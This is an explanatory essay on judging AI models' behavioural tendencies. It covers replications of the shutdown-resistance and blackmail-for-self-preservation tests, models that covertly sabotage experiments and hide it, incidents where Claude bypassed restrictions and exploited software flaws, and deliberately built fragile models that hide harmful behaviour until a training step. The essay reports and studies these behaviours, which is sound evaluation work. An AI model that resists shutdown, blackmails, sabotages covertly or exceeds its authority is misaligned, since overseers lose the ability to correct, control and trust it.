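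Claims about motives can be even harder to settle. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that, under this definition, no record of behaviour can show that a system believes its decisions are unfair or close to fair. They also prove that observations from additional experimental settings can tighten the limits on predictions about a system's actions. For example, if doctors can't fix several factors at once, they may still learn something by fixing one at a time.

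### When a profile expires

Once the developer trains a model further, its old profile becomes a prediction about a different set of weights. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no black-box test, meaning one that examines only a model's inputs and outputs, can guarantee good behaviour after even one more training step, no matter how many questions the test includes.

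Different weights can produce identical outputs but respond differently to training. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn gives the same outputs with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 10 and 0.1, so no black-box test can distinguish the two versions. Suppose both are trained for one step towards an output of 2 on an input of 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The first version's output rises from 1 to 1.21, and the second's rises from 1 to 11.01. Large neural networks have many more ways to vary their weights without changing their outputs, and Bakman and colleagues show that this can be enough to hide any amount of bad behaviour until the next training step.

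They also tested this on two small language models, deliberately building "fragile" versions that behaved well until an update. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B before and after one training step on 32 ordinary examples of following instructions, as scores from 0 to 1:

| Test | Ordinary model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.975 → 0.973 | 0.954 → 0.085 |
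| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.588 → 0.582 | 0.549 → 0.062 |
| Revealing supposedly forgotten information | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

The effect depended on the update. After a step on maths problems instead, the fragile model's score for harmful requests was still 0.923. Also, unlike the models in the proof, the language models were not exact copies of their ordinary counterparts, so a sufficiently thorough test might have distinguished them.

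Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such models, and the ordinary models in their experiment barely changed. Despite the proof, then, old results may still be relevant after an update. Their relevance depends on evidence about how much this kind of update usually changes behaviour, which passing the old test can't supply.

An evaluator can keep using the data from an old profile but give it less weight. The original test found six false reports in 60 runs. Suppose a test of the updated assistant finds five in 20. With the Jeffreys prior, pooling all the runs gives an estimated rate of 14%, ignoring the old runs gives 26%, and counting each old run as a fifth of a new one gives 20%. The choice of weight is a judgement, so the evaluator should report the new result separately and show how the estimate changes with the weight. After a major update, or when the behaviour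 is serious, she should give the old runs no weight.

A profile can also become out of date because of changes outside the weights, such as a new system prompt, tool or group of customers.

### How people generalise from a few answers

Most people decide how to use a model without a formal profile of it. They see a few of its answers and form expectations about the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this step the human generalisation function. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

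For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer changed nobody's expectations about the second, so the researchers concentrated on pairs more likely to have an effect. They then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict whether people would change their expectations, with an AUROC of 0.81. It predicted that people would do so 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one.

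The researchers also compared these predicted expectations with the performance of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best when correct and incorrect answers mattered equally, but worst when mistakes were so serious that a user would need to be 99% confident. This suggests that people can misplace more trust in a more capable model. The evidence is limited, though, because the scores in the high-stakes case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the models are now old.

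Later experiments help explain where such expectations come from. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume AI systems find the same things difficult as humans do. ChatGPT's success on a set of maths problems was unrelated to how hard people found each problem, but participants still expected it to do worse on the harder ones, and they lost more confidence when it failed an easy one. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, parents saw answers that were equally useless but differed in how understandable the mistake was. The less understandable mistakes reduced confidence by 80% more, and 39% of the parents who saw them then chose a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other parents.

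How mistakes on easy tasks affect use is less certain. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people used an AI tool less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use more than errors on hard ones. Difficulty did affect how well people expected the tool to perform, but this may not have changed how much they used it.

People carry expectations from one kind of task to another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they weren't. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. When someone's estimate of its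 accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher. The carry-over was misleading here, but some could be reasonable for a real system whose abilities are related.

Within a task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the strong reactions that Dreyfuss and Raux found, because people may respond too little to an ordinary run of successes and failures but too much to a mistake that no competent person would make.

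These studies mostly concern whether answers are correct. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) is more relevant to propensity, because it asked people to predict the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's.

An evaluator has more data than these participants, but she could make similar mistakes when she reads a striking transcript. She might expect a person who lies about finished work to also email clients behind a manager's back, so she may treat one behaviour as evidence of the other in the assistant. She can test that connection by checking, across several versions of the assistant, whether those that misreport more often also send more unauthorised emails.

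## What happened when reported tendencies were tested again?

In 2025, researchers reported that some AI models sabotaged their own shutdown to keep working, and that some blackmailed a person who planned to replace them. Newspapers covered both claims, and a member of the US Congress cited the shutdown results in a hearing. Other researchers have since repeated the tests with different instructions, newer models and new scenarios.

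### Interfering with a shutdown

The shutdown claim came from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. They had models solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

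Import AI (2025) reported the first counts of runs in which models resisted shutdown: 79 of 100 for OpenAI's o3, 30 for codex-mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a later paper on 13 models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of runs. Telling the models to comply with a shutdown lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when also told to comply even if doing so interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over all others.

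One explanation is that the models were trying to preserve themselves. Another is that they were trying to finish the maths, which the user had also asked for. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an attempt to separate the two. The researchers rebuilt the test from Palisade's transcripts and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version:

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
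|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The advance instruction multiplied the odds of compliance by about 70. The last row is the most useful for choosing between the explanations, because a model that valued its own survival would have a reason to resist even after finishing the maths, which a model resisting only in order to finish would not have. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each.

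These results don't rule out a weak preference for survival. Even if the runs were independent, 1,000 without resistance would only put the rate below about 0.3%, and only for that version of the test. The clarified instructions also changed two things at once, telling Gemini both what took priority and how to comply. The researchers had noticed that it sometimes stopped issuing commands because it treated this as the way to accept the shutdown.

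The results also depend on how runs are scored. In Google DeepMind's runs without an advance instruction, Gemini failed to comply at once 93% of the time, counting anything other than an immediate request for the next problem, including attempts to save work. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, and its first count for the same model was 9 in 100.

Gemini also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. It did so in a third of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, and in 89% of the smaller number of non-compliant runs with one. Its behaviour in this test may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do if it treated the shutdown as real.

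### What remains in dispute

A Palisade researcher replied that unclear instructions cannot explain all of the interference. Some models still interfered after very explicit instructions, and moving the instructions from the user's message to the developer's prompt made interference more common. That would be surprising if unclear priorities were the whole cause, since developers generally train models to give the developer's instructions more weight than the user's. Palisade also tried harder maths problems, in case easy ones had made the test look like a puzzle, and found almost no effect.

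Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than its own instructions. The two teams therefore agree that wording has a large effect, but disagree about what the remaining resistance shows. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, the model whose resistance seems hardest to explain by unclear instructions.

In the discussion of Google DeepMind's results, a critic argued that finishing the task is not a reassuring motive. Theorists have long predicted that AI systems would avoid shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal, a pattern called instrumental convergence. The critic thought the models had reasoned this way and that explicit instructions had merely outweighed that reasoning. A defender of the re-analysis answered that a goal set by a prompt is much easier to control than one that a model carries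 between contexts. They disagree mainly about whether instructions will still outweigh such reasoning in models trained on much longer tasks, which neither set of experiments tested.

In December 2025, Palisade Research still maintained that some models had disabled shutdown scripts despite explicit instructions not to. But it acknowledged that current behavioural research mostly shows that a behaviour can occur, and reveals less than Palisade would like about when and why models act as they do. It planned to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically. In a follow-up with a robot, it found that explicit instructions reduced but did not eliminate resistance to shutdown in simulated trials.

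A short replication published by BlueDot proposes keeping the clarified instructions while raising the pressure to finish or making the shutdown look like a system fault. If resistance to shutdown returned, Google DeepMind's instructions would have prevented it in one scenario without removing the tendency. Google DeepMind's researchers consider this plausible and don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

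### Blackmail in a simulated company

In the blackmail test, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave a model access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's research covered 16 models. Some blackmailed the supervisor when they faced replacement but had no conflicting goal, and warnings in the prompt did not reliably stop them. These results are harder to attribute to an unfinished task than the maths test results are.

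In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) suggested instead that the scenario steered models towards blackmail. They noted that the original team had itself described the scenario as closing off other ways of reaching the goal and putting strong pressure on the model. If they are right, the result is weak evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in a less contrived setting.

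An independent team later reran the published code with five newer models. The team tested three scenarios (blackmail, leaking information and letting someone die) and five versions of the model's goal, with ten runs of each combination. Repeated warnings and threats did little to reduce harmful behaviour. Instructions that ranked the model's goals reduced it more, especially as they became more specific. This supports the view that conflicting goals partly explain the behaviour. However, the team wrote some of the strictest instructions after reading how Gemini 3.0 Pro had justified causing harm, so those instructions still need testing in scenarios that weren't used to develop them.

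Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never took the harmful action in 150 runs of each variation. At best, this puts each rate below about 2%, but the evidence is weaker because the runs came from only three scenarios. Claude's reasoning also indicated that it usually recognised the test. Telling the models they were in a test improved their behaviour only slightly overall, but Claude's rate was already zero, so this can't show what it would have done if it hadn't recognised the test.

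Even a real fall in blackmail could have several causes. Järviniemi and colleagues give a similar example in which a new model interferes with its shutdown less often than an older one. The new model might value its survival less, or it might be less willing to interfere with any procedure people have set up. Only the first change would make it less likely to protect itself in ways that don't interfere with such a procedure, so an evaluator would need new scenarios to tell the two explanations apart.

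### New scenarios for newer models

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They looked for failures elsewhere and, in simulations, found models covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

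In one scenario, an agent on a research team has objected to an experiment, but the project lead is going ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in 2 of 20.

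The 95% interval for Gemini's rate of covert sabotage is 34% to 74%, and a model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a rate of up to about 14%. Lynch and colleagues also warn against using these rates to rank models, because they developed the scenario by testing it on some of them, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini. This may have inflated Gemini's rate, although the same process did not produce covert sabotage in Opus 4.5. Gemini mentioned a possible test in 12 runs. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show an effect.

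Another scenario shows why a single transcript can't establish the direction of a tendency. GPT-5.5 assisted a founder who was closing his company. In one run, it helped him conceal a suspicious payment from investors. In another, it secretly warned the investors after he had told it to stop. An evaluator might call the model too obedient after seeing only the first run, or too independent after seeing only the second.

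### The comparison with ape language research

In a critique written at the UK AI Security Institute, Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs.

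They made four criticisms of the research on scheming:

- **Reliance on anecdotes.** In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and deceived them into solving a test meant to keep out bots. The researcher had suggested the hiring service and operated the website on the model's behalf.
- **Missing hypotheses and controls.** A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although they might simply have been bad moves.
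- **Weak theory.** A model told to recommend one dessert, but informed that another is better, may waver between them. Wavering between finishing a task and shutting down could be the same behaviour with a more alarming story.
- **Exaggerated interpretation.** Words such as "pretending" assume beliefs and intentions. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly may not behave like one offstage.

Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, or that every criticism applies to every study. For example, they accept that o3 tried to hack its chess games, because it attempted to rewrite the board in 74% of them.

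One reply to the criticism of anecdotes is that a single example can show that a behaviour is possible, even without a control group. This doesn't support the claims that some of the reports also made about motives. The dessert comparison is also limited, because it concerns only why a model wavers. Wavering over a shutdown has different consequences from wavering over dessert, since it may make the model harder to stop, whatever the reason for it.

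Later studies answered the criticisms to different degrees:

| Study | Counts | Controls | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 500 or 1,000 runs per version | Shutdown moved to after the task | Formed from transcripts, then tested |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | More than 600,000 runs | Twelve factors varied independently | Research questions registered in advance |
| Lynch and colleagues (2026) | 20 runs per model in each scenario | Some nearby versions of the scenarios | None fixed in advance, since the aim was to find failures |

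Järviniemi and colleagues came closest to meeting all four. They adapted some of their environments from Lynch and colleagues' original scenarios, but varied threats and goal conflicts separately instead of presenting them together. They also avoided the term "misaligned behaviour" because it suggests that a model's values caused the behaviour, when other explanations were often possible. Much of the misconduct they studied was mild, so their results are less informative about blackmail.

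### Incidents outside planned tests

Evidence also came from behaviour that nobody had tried to elicit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude: running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data, and getting past the limits of one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed on 30 July and 9 September.

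Because the targets were real, nobody can dismiss the behaviour as something that occurs only in an invented story, which addresses one part of Summerfield and colleagues' criticism. But we can't tell from the setting alone why Claude acted as it did. It may have been trying to finish a task and treated a restriction as one more obstacle, or it may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do. During an evaluation, it may even have mistaken a real website for part of the exercise.

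*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post by thezvi, reports that Anthropic told Congress a misconfigured evaluation, not misaligned goals, had caused the more serious incidents, and later backed away from that explanation. A misconfiguration can explain how a model got access to outside systems but not why it used that access, and another model with the same access might have stopped.

These incidents show that the models involved can exceed their authority. Estimating how often they do so would also require counting the runs in which a model met a similar restriction and respected it. An evaluator could build new scenarios with simulated websites and the same kind of restriction, and vary whether the instructions explain the restriction. This would show whether clearer limits prevent the behaviour, as they largely did in the maths test.

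### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes an overall rating of the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm through misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intend). It rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", citing a lack of evidence for dangerous goals, limits on the model's ability to deceive, and Anthropic's own monitoring and security.

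Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, assessed the model's risk by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, whose risk the company had already rated as very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall, and Anthropic's tests had found no new concerning alignment properties. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the qualification that the risk was higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

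Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the risk "remains" low and referred readers to the company's August risk report. The word "remains" indicates that the rating had changed before this card, so the difference between the two cards does not by itself show that Opus 5.5 behaved worse than Opus 5. The card does report that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models in one set of agent tests, but this concerns harm requested by users, which Anthropic discusses separately from the alignment rating.

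In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic calls the risk low rather than very low, citing increased uncertainty after the incident disclosures. The new rating isn't a finding that newer models misbehave more often. An incident that tests failed to predict can reduce confidence in those tests even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

The overall rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, depends on separate claims, and such uncertainty could enter through them. They include the claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that unknown, severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. The limitations Anthropic lists include that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects. The report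 also covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported on 14 August, so the incidents were not the only new information Anthropic had to consider.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews a later card that keeps the rating at low. thezvi tentatively agrees with the rating but argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by impression. In thezvi's account of the October debate, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the risk report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Since neither label is a number, readers can't tell how large the earlier change in rating was.

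### Which part of the profile changed

The models' behaviour in the shutdown tests clearly depended on context. Most of the retested models complied when the instructions set a clear priority or the task was already complete. The tests also made self-preservation a less likely explanation for resisting shutdown, although they did not rule it out.

The clearest change in blackmail was a fall in its rate, with some newer models no longer blackmailing in the original scenarios. This result applies only to those models and scenarios, and the reason for the fall is still uncertain. Clearer priorities also reduced harmful behaviour in the models that still showed it, which gives some support to the view that the behaviour depends on context.

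In its revised rating, Anthropic expressed less confidence in an overall judgement but did not change a measured rate or an explanation. To make a more specific revision based on the incidents, Anthropic would need to find out which conditions made Claude exceed its authority and how often it did so under them.
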